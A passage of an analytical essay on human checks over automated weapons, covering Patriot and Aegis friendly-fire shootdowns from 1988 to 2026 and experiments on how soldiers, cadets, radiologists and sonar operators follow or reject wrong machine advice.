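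Two errors are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. They are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 170,000 sorties to one in 6,000. The 18 per cent figure is accurate for that war but a poor forecast for another.

### When automatic fire makes sense

Patriot did well against Iraqi missiles. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes, using evidence from other sensors, and judged the ninth a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. They were fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight. But their short range made them harder to stop, and the coalition wanted to hit them high up in case they carried chemical warheads. Without Patriot, some of the nine might have killed many more people than the three allied airmen Patriot killed.

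The system should fire by itself when the delay from a human check would cause more losses than the check would prevent, which is the same inequality as for the fuel depot's alarm. The table below compares the two losses in numbers of missiles and aircraft, counting a missile that gets through as equal to a friendly aircraft shot down. Only the nine missiles and two false alarms are real figures, and the rest are assumed. Checking lets through 30 per cent of the missiles in a heavy raid, when they arrive faster than a crew can examine them, and 5 per cent when they come singly. A careful crew catches 90 per cent of false alarms and a compliant one catches 10 per cent.

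| Situation | Real missiles | False alarms | Missiles lost to delay | Aircraft saved by checking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy raid, careful crew | 200 | 2 | 60 | 1.8 | Fire automatically |
| Iraq 2003, careful crew | 9 | 2 | 0.45 | 1.8 | Check first |
| Iraq 2003, compliant crew | 9 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.2 | Fire automatically |

The software and its error rate are the same in all three rows. Automatic mode is clearly right in a heavy raid, and Hawley supports it there despite his criticism, because operators who insisted on examining each track could be overwhelmed. A careful check is better in a war with nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights. The last row supports better training more than it supports automatic fire. Hawley similarly says that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

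The result in the second row depends on how much harm a missile would do if it got through. If it might carry a chemical warhead, and getting through would be five times as bad as losing an aircraft, the delay is as harmful as losing 2.25 aircraft, and automatic fire is again the better choice. A reasonable commander could have chosen automatic fire against ballistic missiles.

The case for firing quickly at supposed anti-radiation missiles was much weaker. Nine of the eleven engagements were against ballistic missiles and the other two hit friendly aircraft, so no Patriot engaged a genuine anti-radiation missile during the war. With no real threats of this kind, delay would have done no harm, and any effective check would have been worthwhile. The crew in Kuwait could not have known this on the third night of the war. But whoever set the criteria could have asked how likely such an attack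 was, and required stronger evidence before the software raised an anti-radiation missile alarm.

### What the Army changed

The quickest change came after Patriot shot down the F/A-18, when the US Air Force, which controls Patriot's engagements, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. This largely took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission. The batteries launched nothing more, and Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at them. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

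The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, linking air defence systems more closely and giving operators more control. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command asked for an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, and for a cockpit warning covering every way the Tornado's IFF could fail. Both British measures are cheap, and either might have alerted the crew.

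The Army rewrote some of Patriot's software. It also tried out a fire coordination centre, a larger battalion-level team that would take over the decision to shoot, because it thought two people in a van were no longer enough. Hawley and his colleagues watched the operational test. Units completed their training events without reaching the required performance, and friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still common in the test. The request to release the new software mostly left out the human problems that the test exposed.

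Ten years later Hawley reported some progress. The Army had accepted that the system was not always right, which he considered perhaps the most important change, and it had added oversight to firing decisions. Trainees now practised with incidents like those of 2003 and learned how to question the software's labels. But training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still moved on before they became really proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley thought Patriot units fell short of the high-reliability organisations researchers had studied, such as carrier flight decks.

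### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Early on 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war against Iran, three American F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait. All six aircrew ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), issued the same day, said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. The incident resembled 2003 in that it involved allied jets, incoming missiles and Kuwaiti airspace.

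That comparison was premature, since "air defences" can mean a fighter as well as a missile battery. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that by 3 March, people familiar with the incident said ground fire was no longer the leading theory. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* cites a subsequent Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the jets.

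If a pilot chose the targets, the incident is poor evidence about automatic classification, although machines may still have contributed to it. *Drie Amerikaanse F-15's verloren door toedoen van één F-18* (Up in the Sky, 2026) mentions speculation about faulty IFF or confused communication with ground controllers, and says that investigators were also looking at ground-based systems. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the lack of a friendly reply does not by itself justify an attack, and that the pilot should then identify the aircraft by eye.

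The Kuwaitis had reason to be nervous, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba the previous morning. Radar had not detected the drone, and a loudspeaker had announced the all-clear about 20 minutes before the strike, according to an Army review described in The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). Missing a threat can make people quicker to fire the next day.

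Investigators faced similar uncertainty when a US F-16 went down over the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. IBTimes UK's *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026) reported that friendly fire, enemy fire and mechanical failure were all still possible a day later.

Neither government appears to have published a final finding on the loss of the three F-15Es. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026), published in September, said that images pointed to a missile from an F/A-18 in at least one of the losses, but that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. In October, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) attributed the losses to friendly fire, citing only what CENTCOM had reported on the day of the losses.

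## Aegis cruisers: the Vincennes in 1988 and the Gettysburg in 2024

The Patriot crews of 2003 were small and had learned to trust the software's labels. The US Navy's Aegis cruisers carry a much larger team, which the Navy expects to decide what to shoot at. Even so, crews on two of these cruisers have fired at harmless aircraft. In July 1988 USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, although the ship's radar was recording the flight correctly. In December 2024 USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter and narrowly missed another, after weeks of trouble with its equipment for recognising friendly aircraft.

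### What Aegis leaves to the crew

Aegis combines a long-range radar, computers that track many objects at once, and the ship's missiles. The crew run it from a combat information centre, where operators sit at individual consoles and senior officers face large shared screens.

The crew can automate parts of the job by switching on sets of rules, which the Navy calls doctrines. When no doctrine is active, sailors label each radar track as friendly, unknown or hostile based on its position, speed, electronic emissions and response to identification friend or foe (IFF). Identification doctrine assigns those labels automatically. Auto SM doctrine picks out threatening targets but leaves the launch to a person. Kahn and colleagues compare it to Patriot's semi-automatic mode, and Auto-Special to Patriot's automatic mode. On both the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, the captain made the decision to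 fire.

### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

In 1988 Iran and Iraq were at war, and American warships were escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf. An Iraqi jet had hit USS Stark by mistake the year before. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and American commanders had warned of a possible attack over the Fourth of July weekend.

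On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired at the Vincennes's helicopter. At 10:13 a.m. Bandar Abbas time, the ship opened fire on two groups of boats. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule, on a route that passed almost directly over the ship. The timeline below, with distances in nautical miles, comes from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), an inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

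| Time | Distance | Recorded altitude | In the combat information centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles | just after take-off | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 miles | 6,160 feet | An operator reports a military code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| 10:21 | 29 miles | 7,000 feet | The crew tell headquarters they intend to fire at 20 miles; one officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
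| 10:22 | 20 miles | 10,000 feet | The captain, Will Rogers, holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 to 14 miles | 11,230 to 12,000 feet | Crew members report that the aircraft is descending; Rogers decides to fire |
| 10:24 | 8 miles | 13,500 feet | The first of two missiles hits the airliner |

The gun battle went on throughout. One of the ship's two main guns jammed, and when the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, books and loose equipment flew off the consoles. Rogers had known about the aircraft for less than four minutes, and for most of that time he was watching the boats.

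### The climb that the crew reported as a descent

The ship's data tapes show an airliner climbing steadily at about 380 knots and sending only one IFF code, 6760, in Mode III, which civilian aircraft use. But after the engagement, the crew reported a target descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots and sending code 1100 in Mode II, a military mode.

The military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator had selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas, but the console's IFF query covered a fixed range that the operator had to move by hand to follow the airliner. The range stayed near the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions that day were carrying signals unusually far, so a reply from a military aircraft on the ground could have reached the ship and appeared to belong to the airliner.

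Nobody has explained the false reports of a descent as convincingly. The sailor who made them most insistently had a console that showed the altitude rising. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress, already sure of what is happening, unconsciously distorts information to fit. Fogarty offered a simpler possibility, that the sailor read out only the range or confused it with the altitude. At that moment the range in miles and the altitude in thousands of feet were both in the low teens, but only the range was falling.

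Other sailors in the same room had been reading the correct altitude aloud in their radio warnings to the aircraft, giving it as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. Rogers's air-warfare adviser could have checked the readout on the console in front of him, but told investigators, "I reacted to people." Three other members of the watch supported the report of a descent. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently, in which case their support added little to the original report.

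The crew's experience also suggested a fighter. In the previous month, American ships in the region had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two commercial. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf every week, but crews challenged only the few aircraft that worried them. Anyone who judged by past challenges would have badly underestimated the chance that an approaching aircraft was an airliner.

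A sailor checked the airline timetable but found no matching flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark room, a difference in time zones and the airliner's late departure.

### How far the machine was right

Fogarty judged that Aegis had performed excellently, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. The inquiry does not support the further claim by Kahn and colleagues that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft, and its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The civilian code was only a clue, since any aircraft can send one and Iranian military aircraft sometimes did. The misleading military code had come through the ship's own equipment.

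The displays also made the correct data hard to use. The large screens in front of the captain could show an aircraft's course, speed and label, but not its current altitude. Altitude appeared only among other numbers on small console readouts, and nothing indicated whether it was rising or falling. Rogers did not normally use his readout and relied on operators with more training on it. A large screen also showed the airliner's 20-mile-wide corridor as a single line. Flight 655 was well inside the corridor, but Rogers took its distance of more than three miles from the centre as a sign that it was not an airliner.

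Crowe and the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, watched a partial reconstruction on a mock-up of the system. Crowe then recommended putting the vital information on the large screens, including whether a contact was climbing or descending. Aegis had measured the flight correctly, but its designers had not put the most useful measurement where the person making the decision would see it.

Better displays might not have prevented the shootdown. Crowe thought the false report of a descent was unlikely to have affected the decision to fire, because an unidentified aircraft was still heading for the ship from a military airfield without answering warnings. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the final report of a descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent, which supports Crist's view.

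The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft harmless because of its path, its lack of radar emissions, past experience and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Some of his crew recalled recognising it as a regular pilgrimage flight. This is only a rough comparison with the Vincennes, because the Sides was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not flying towards it.

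The inquiry found no negligence by American personnel and said that Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly into a battle. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare adviser for not checking the altitude, but Carlucci withdrew it on Crowe's advice. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe said at the press conference that Rogers never received clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. This defence shows how much the first label mattered, because once an operator had marked the track "assumed enemy", the crew needed proof that it was harmless. The airliner's pilot was probably not listening to the warning frequency and so could not provide that proof.

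### Two missiles at returning jets

The Gettysburg had the latest version of Aegis when it joined the fight against Yemen's Houthi forces in the Red Sea (American Homefront Project, 2025).

The Gettysburg protected the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and directed air defence for the carrier's strike group. On the evening of 21 December 2024, the group launched air strikes on Yemen, and the Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected.

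Air Force Times gives the fullest account of the Navy's 152-page investigation, released in December 2025. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, two F/A-18s were returning to the carrier. The Gettysburg's crew believed every friendly aircraft had already landed, and had labelled both jets "unknown". They mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired an SM-2 missile at each within about a minute.

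The first jet's crew thought the ship was aiming at a drone until the missile turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and both survived. The second crew lit their afterburners and were about to eject when the motor of a second missile burned out. That missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The Gettysburg also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire.

A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us," and the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that the crew had labelled as a missile, but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), the investigators thought the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot. The launches were so close together that the order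 would have had to come very quickly. The rest of the delay still mattered because other friendly aircraft could have come under fire. On the carrier flight decks that Rochlin and colleagues studied, by contrast, the lowest-ranking sailor could stop operations at once.

### Equipment that failed quietly

The crew had several ways to recognise a friendly jet, but most of them were not working properly. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening, though it came back more than two hours before the shots. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the identification friend or foe (IFF) display was sometimes out of date, sometimes left out encrypted replies, and sometimes failed to match replies with tracks. The crew had also kept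 the ship's radar coverage reduced until shortly before the engagement so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was not working. Investigators blamed the "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were functioning properly, along with distractions. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail in obvious ways. Her advice applies here too, because operators see no reply both when the IFF display is faulty and when the contact is a missile that cannot reply.

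The effect of that false belief is easy to calculate for an invented case. Let m be the number of incoming missiles for each friendly jet nearby, s the share of friendly jets whose own transponders have failed, and b the chance that the ship's IFF is down. A missile never replies, so the odds that a silent contact is a missile are

m / (b + (1−b)·s) to 1.

With one missile for every two friendly jets (m = 0.5) and 2 per cent of transponders out of order (s = 0.02), the results are:

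| Chance that the ship's IFF is down | Chance that a silent contact is a missile |
|---|---|
| 0% | 96% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 30% | 61% |
| 100% | 33% |

The screen looks the same in every row. A captain who is sure that IFF works will be 96 per cent confident of facing a missile, but if the system is dead, the true probability is 33 per cent. The belief that all friendly aircraft had landed was even more damaging, because it implied that no friendly jets were left to mistake for missiles.

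Having a person decide therefore gave little protection against the IFF fault. A captain who studies the faulty display more carefully will only become more confident in the same wrong answer. To correct the error, the captain needs information that it has not affected, such as a radio call to the pilots or the carrier's own count of aircraft still in the air.

The Washington Times (2025) reports that "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly. The investigators concluded that people across the strike group had both the knowledge and the time to prevent the shootdown, and called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". Equipment faults gave the captain a wrong picture of the situation, but they don't explain why nobody corrected it.

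Part of the reason was that the cruiser and the carrier had hardly worked together. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had rejoined it in the Red Sea three days earlier. Its crew took no part in planning that day's strikes, and the air wing's air defence briefing did not reach every unit involved. When commanders reassigned some returning strike aircraft to hunt drones and missiles, the cruiser's captain was surprised enough to call superiors. One strike group official told investigators that the joint training had been a list of items to get through, with no time to fix what went wrong.

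### Do sailors trust their machines less than soldiers do?

In November 2024, a month before the Gettysburg fired, Kahn and colleagues published their comparison of the Army and the Navy for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They argued that the two services had developed opposite habits with very similar systems. The Army tended to rely on the machine, and its guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy relied more on its sailors, assigning several qualified people to identify each track even when Aegis could do it automatically, and it warned them in a 1991 training manual that IFF might be faulty.

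Kahn and colleagues present the Vincennes as a case where bias against automation did harm. The air-warfare adviser trusted colleagues over the console, which fits that description. But Aegis never recommended holding fire, so the crew had no machine advice to reject. They overlooked data that was hard to see, which is different from bias against automation.

The Gettysburg fits the comparison less well. Its crew belonged to the service that supposedly favours human judgement, and a human decided to fire, but the crew relied on IFF and Link 16 without checking that either worked. This was automation bias of omission, because they treated the lack of a friendly signal as information. Sailors who decide for themselves when to fire may still trust their instruments too much, and the comparison does not separate how sailors decide to fire from how far they trust their instruments clearly enough.

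If a contact gives no IFF reply, the 1991 manual rightly tells crews to get as many air units as possible to look at it, which would bring in independent evidence. It also wrongly tells them to assume the contact is an enemy if time is short. The Gettysburg's crew acted on a similar assumption, although investigators thought the crew had time to check. The manual is too old to show how the Navy trained that crew, and one incident cannot overturn a comparison of two services. But the investigation supports Kahn and colleagues' broader argument that training and procedures shape how people use the same technology.

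Automatic fire would probably not have saved the F/A-18s, because the software would have lacked the same replies. It might even have fired at the third jet. On the Vincennes, the result would have depended on the conditions the crew had set. The airliner would have been spared if they had ruled out firing at climbing aircraft, but not if they had set the software to treat every unidentified aircraft on a closing course as hostile.

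### What the Navy repaired

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), listed three causes: too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the strike group. It did not mention the equipment, but officials told reporters at TWZ that the IFF problem was a software fault affecting ships well beyond the Gettysburg, and that the Navy had spent over $55 million since the shootdown on correcting Aegis deficiencies. The Navy had also started 15 training initiatives.

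The Navy blacked out the names and punishments in the published report. Air Force Times says the Navy relieved the Gettysburg's captain in January 2025, while The Washington Times describes the departure as the end of a standard two-year tour. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some of the blame for failing to consider the combined risks of faulty equipment and a strike group short of practice. Officers knew about many of these problems separately, but reports of the equipment failures did not properly reach the commanders who could have weighed them together.

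## Experiments on people who take advice from machines

Experimenters can give hundreds of people the same task, make the machine's advice wrong on purpose, and count how many notice. Nobody can rerun the Gettysburg's engagement this way to see whether a better-rehearsed crew would have held fire. These experiments provide the most direct evidence on whether a human check works, although most use short tasks in which a mistake hurts nobody.

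### Why a steady machine is hard to watch

In 1993 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published an experiment in which volunteers in a simple flight simulation steered and managed the fuel by hand while monitoring an automatic system that dealt with engine faults. The volunteers were supposed to step in when the system occasionally missed a fault. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others. Those with the constant system missed far more of its failures. The problem disappeared when people only had to watch the system, so those who missed failures had probably been looking elsewhere.

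Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed in 1999 that an imperfect aid can be worse than none. Some participants had only a set of gauges, while others had the same gauges and a computer that alerted them when something needed attention. When the computer gave no alert for an event, its users often missed it, while people with gauges alone usually noticed it. Many users also followed a wrong instruction from the computer that the gauges contradicted. Later writers on automation bias describe these as errors of omission and commission.

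In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people did worse when it failed. The harm was greatest when the machine chose what to do as well as analysing information. At a fuel depot, for example, software that picks the next tank would leave the operator less ready for a fault than software that only calculates the time remaining.

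Newer work on control rooms fits the favourable half of that result. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared several degrees of automation in a simulation of controlling a nuclear plant's steam generator. The settings they called "consensual operation" and "high automation" gave the best overall results. Those overall results do not show how the same people would cope if the automation broke down.

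### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. Participants practised five times with no time limit and learned after each attempt whether they were right.

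Participants then completed ten test rounds. The first five allowed 10 seconds and obscured parts of the aircraft, and the last five allowed 7 seconds and hid one feature completely. After a participant answered, a "team member" usually offered advice, and the participant could change the answer. Participants saw the adviser described as a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right.

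Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as beginners' overconfidence, in which people who know a little about AI trust it too much, then learn its limits as they learn more.

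The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because the 23 per cent includes changes that corrected a mistake on good advice as well as changes that abandoned a right answer. An appendix separates the two for people who had done badly in practice. Among those with little AI background, only about half of the changes were corrections, no better than chance, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. This supports the idea that knowledge helps people to use advice well, but it doesn't show that beginners trust AI more than complete novices should.

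### Cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Answers changed after advice | 14% | 23% |
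| Wrong AI advice followed, easier rounds | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95% confidence interval for wrong advice followed | 4.4–12.1% | 15.0–21.3% |

The figures for wrong advice measure automation bias. They cover only rounds in which the AI was wrong and the participant could have seen this by checking the guide, and they are adjusted for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI. Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. If first answers in these rounds were as accurate as in practice, the cadets gave up about one in nine of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and the public gave up about one in three.

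Much of that gap may come from skill at recognising aircraft. With only two possible answers, a person who is right 52 per cent of the time is close to guessing, and a guesser loses nothing on average by taking advice. The gap remained after an adjustment for practice scores, but a score out of five measures skill poorly. Luck alone would have produced most of the spread in scores among members of the public even if they had all been equally skilled, so the adjustment can't have removed all the effect of skill.

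A Defense One headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), is stronger than the experiment supports, because the experiment did not train one group of cadets and leave another untrained. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching on AI and high-stakes decisions may explain the result, but they acknowledge they cannot prove it. Their analysis gives some reason to doubt this explanation, since people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice once the other factors were taken into account.

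The samples were also tested at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots had become common. Whether people believe an AI may depend on whether they have watched one make mistakes, even though, as Kahn and colleagues point out, identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. The cadets were also volunteers, 45 per cent of those invited, and all came from one institution.

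Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the label made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would be sensible to trust tested equipment more in a real unit, but in the experiment "tested" advice was no more likely to be right than "untested" advice, so the cadets were responding to the label.

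The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of cases, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This figure seems to include cadets whose answers already matched the advice. The calculation uses 516 cases, which is almost exactly the expected number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × five easier rounds × 44 per cent = 519). If the 516 are all the easier rounds with AI advice, a cadet who was already right, received matching advice and kept the same answer was counted as averse to algorithms. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice.

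### Professionals doing their own jobs

People who know the task might be harder to mislead. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants, who had little reason to check the machine's advice. All four studies without the bias tested experts on tasks that resembled their work. When other studies found the bias under those conditions, the effects were much weaker.

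Radiologists are an exception. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Twelve of the next forty were wrong. On those, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and still fell from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The radiologists may have given way so much more often than the cadets because rating a mammogram is a matter of degree and they had no guide that could prove the suggestion wrong.

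The experiment closest to a real watch tested 36 active-duty US military personnel trained to find threats such as mines on the sea floor. For *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) kept these operators awake for about 24 hours and had them search sonar images in four sessions, the last of which began at seven the next morning. In three sessions, software circled possible targets, some of them wrongly, and the operators accepted or rejected each circle.

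| Session with the software | Wrong cues accepted | Right cues rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 27% | 22% |
| After midnight | 21% | 17% |
| Next morning | 23% | 19% |

The operators rejected roughly three-quarters of the software's false alarms, but also about a fifth of its correct detections. They found 79 per cent of the main targets in the daytime with or without the software, so it gave them no measurable benefit. Lack of sleep did not clearly change these results, but it made the operators worse at judging their own work. By morning they were more confident in their own false alarms than they had been the day before. They also trusted the software less, although its performance had not changed.

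Smith and colleagues cannot show that the software protected tired operators from mistakes, because nobody searched without it at night. The night sessions also came last, so the operators' extra practice could have hidden some effects of fatigue.

At these rates, if right and wrong cues are equally common, checking 100 of each prevents about 75 false alarms but misses about 20 real threats. By this rough estimate, the check is worthwhile only if missing a threat is less than about four times as bad as acting on a false alarm. For a ship choosing a route, sailing over a real mine is far worse than avoiding a harmless rock, so the navigator should avoid every circled spot. For a weapon aimed at an unidentified aircraft, the check could easily be worthwhile.

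### Soldiers who doubted the machine

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a copy of a real targeting system's interface. The participants read about possible strikes and decided whether to approve them. They approved more strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians might die. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that the researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

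That result counts against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes, but it does not show that they would catch a wrong target. A group can approve fewer of a machine's recommendations overall and still approve the bad ones as readily as the good ones. Lower approval is also not necessarily algorithm aversion in the strict sense, which requires the machine to be the more reliable source. Someone equally cautious about human and computer reports may still trust both too much.

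Other experiments on battlefield decisions have had mixed results. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants identified targets in two simulations and then received an AI's opinion, which was random. Their accuracy fell by about 20 per cent. They were more willing to reverse a decision that someone was an enemy than a decision that someone was a civilian ally, so advice against killing swayed them more easily than advice to kill. Researchers for the Australian Army Research Centre found that AI input made no detectable difference to their participants' decisions, apparently because people trusted what they could see.

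These findings are compatible if people rely on advice when their own evidence is weak. The Australian participants had direct evidence that they trusted, but the Patriot crews of 2003 could not see the aircraft and had trained to rely on the software's labels.

### Remedies, including some that failed

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested in 2000 whether adding a second person would be a safeguard, and found that two-person crews made as many errors of omission and commission as people working alone. Training that explained automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. The training may remind people to question a machine's instructions, which doesn't help when the machine gives none.

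A crew may also talk less when a machine is present. Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist, describes NASA experiments in an article for the Modern War Institute. Flight crews using electronic checklists with automated cues followed wrong cues more often than crews using paper checklists, and discussed their decisions less. A second pilot adds little protection if both pilots accept the same cue without discussing it.

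Better evidence supports having people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants judged defendants' guilt using an AI that was sometimes wrong. They were less accurate when they saw its mistaken assessment before judging for themselves. But the cadets, the public and the participants in the killing simulations all answered first, and some still abandoned a right answer after seeing the machine's. Answering first also takes time, which an air defence crew may not have.

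Explanations have had mixed results. Giving the Israeli participants more detail about the intelligence eliminated the gap between human and machine recommendations. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations also encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But if explanations lead soldiers to approve more of the software's strikes, that is an improvement only when the software is right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding. The most effective designs in that review made people verify the output themselves.

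The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. In *A Deliberate Cognitive Friction Framework for AI Overreliance Mitigation in Nuclear MCRs*, Kang proposes slowing operators down on purpose so that they don't accept AI advice uncritically. This is still a proposal, but the experiment suggests where to add the extra step. Requiring a written reason only when an operator overrules the computer would discourage necessary corrections. It would be more useful to ask for evidence before an operator accepts a high-stakes recommendation.

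### From a twelve-minute test to a night watch

The West Point test took a median of 12 minutes and earned each cadet a bonus of 0.1 per cent of the course points. Researchers can use it to show that one group follows wrong advice more often than another under the same conditions, but not to estimate how often a missile crew would do so in the tenth hour of a shift.

One reason is that the machines in these experiments are wrong far more often than most working systems. The AI gave wrong advice in about half of the aircraft rounds and on 12 of the last 40 mammograms. Experimenters need frequent errors to get enough cases to count. If the advice were wrong once in 1,000 aircraft, a cadet judging one every ten seconds would work for nearly three hours, on average, before seeing a mistake. By then the cadet would have good reason to stop checking. In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite,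 Lyell and Coiera found that people made more errors with a consistently very accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Experiments with frequent machine errors may therefore overstate how well people would monitor these systems on duty.

Rare targets cause a similar problem. Each sonar search contained ten target objects, but Smith and colleagues note that operators on real missions often search an entire set of images without finding any. People who rarely find a target tend to stop searching too soon.

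The effect of danger is harder to predict. The Israeli participants trusted the software less when more civilian lives were at risk. Hay expects some commanders in combat to defer to the AI instead, because an officer who follows it can claim to have used the best tool available, while one who overrules it and is wrong may look reckless. The evidence on whether time pressure worsens automation bias is also inconsistent, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology.

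Hay wants the Army to run its own experiments at its combat training centres, for example by comparing rested units with sleep-deprived ones. Commanders could also test crews during ordinary shifts. Airport security already does this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices them. An air defence unit could do the same with false tracks on a simulator or a console that cannot fire.

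## Software that proposes targets: Gaza and the Minab school strike

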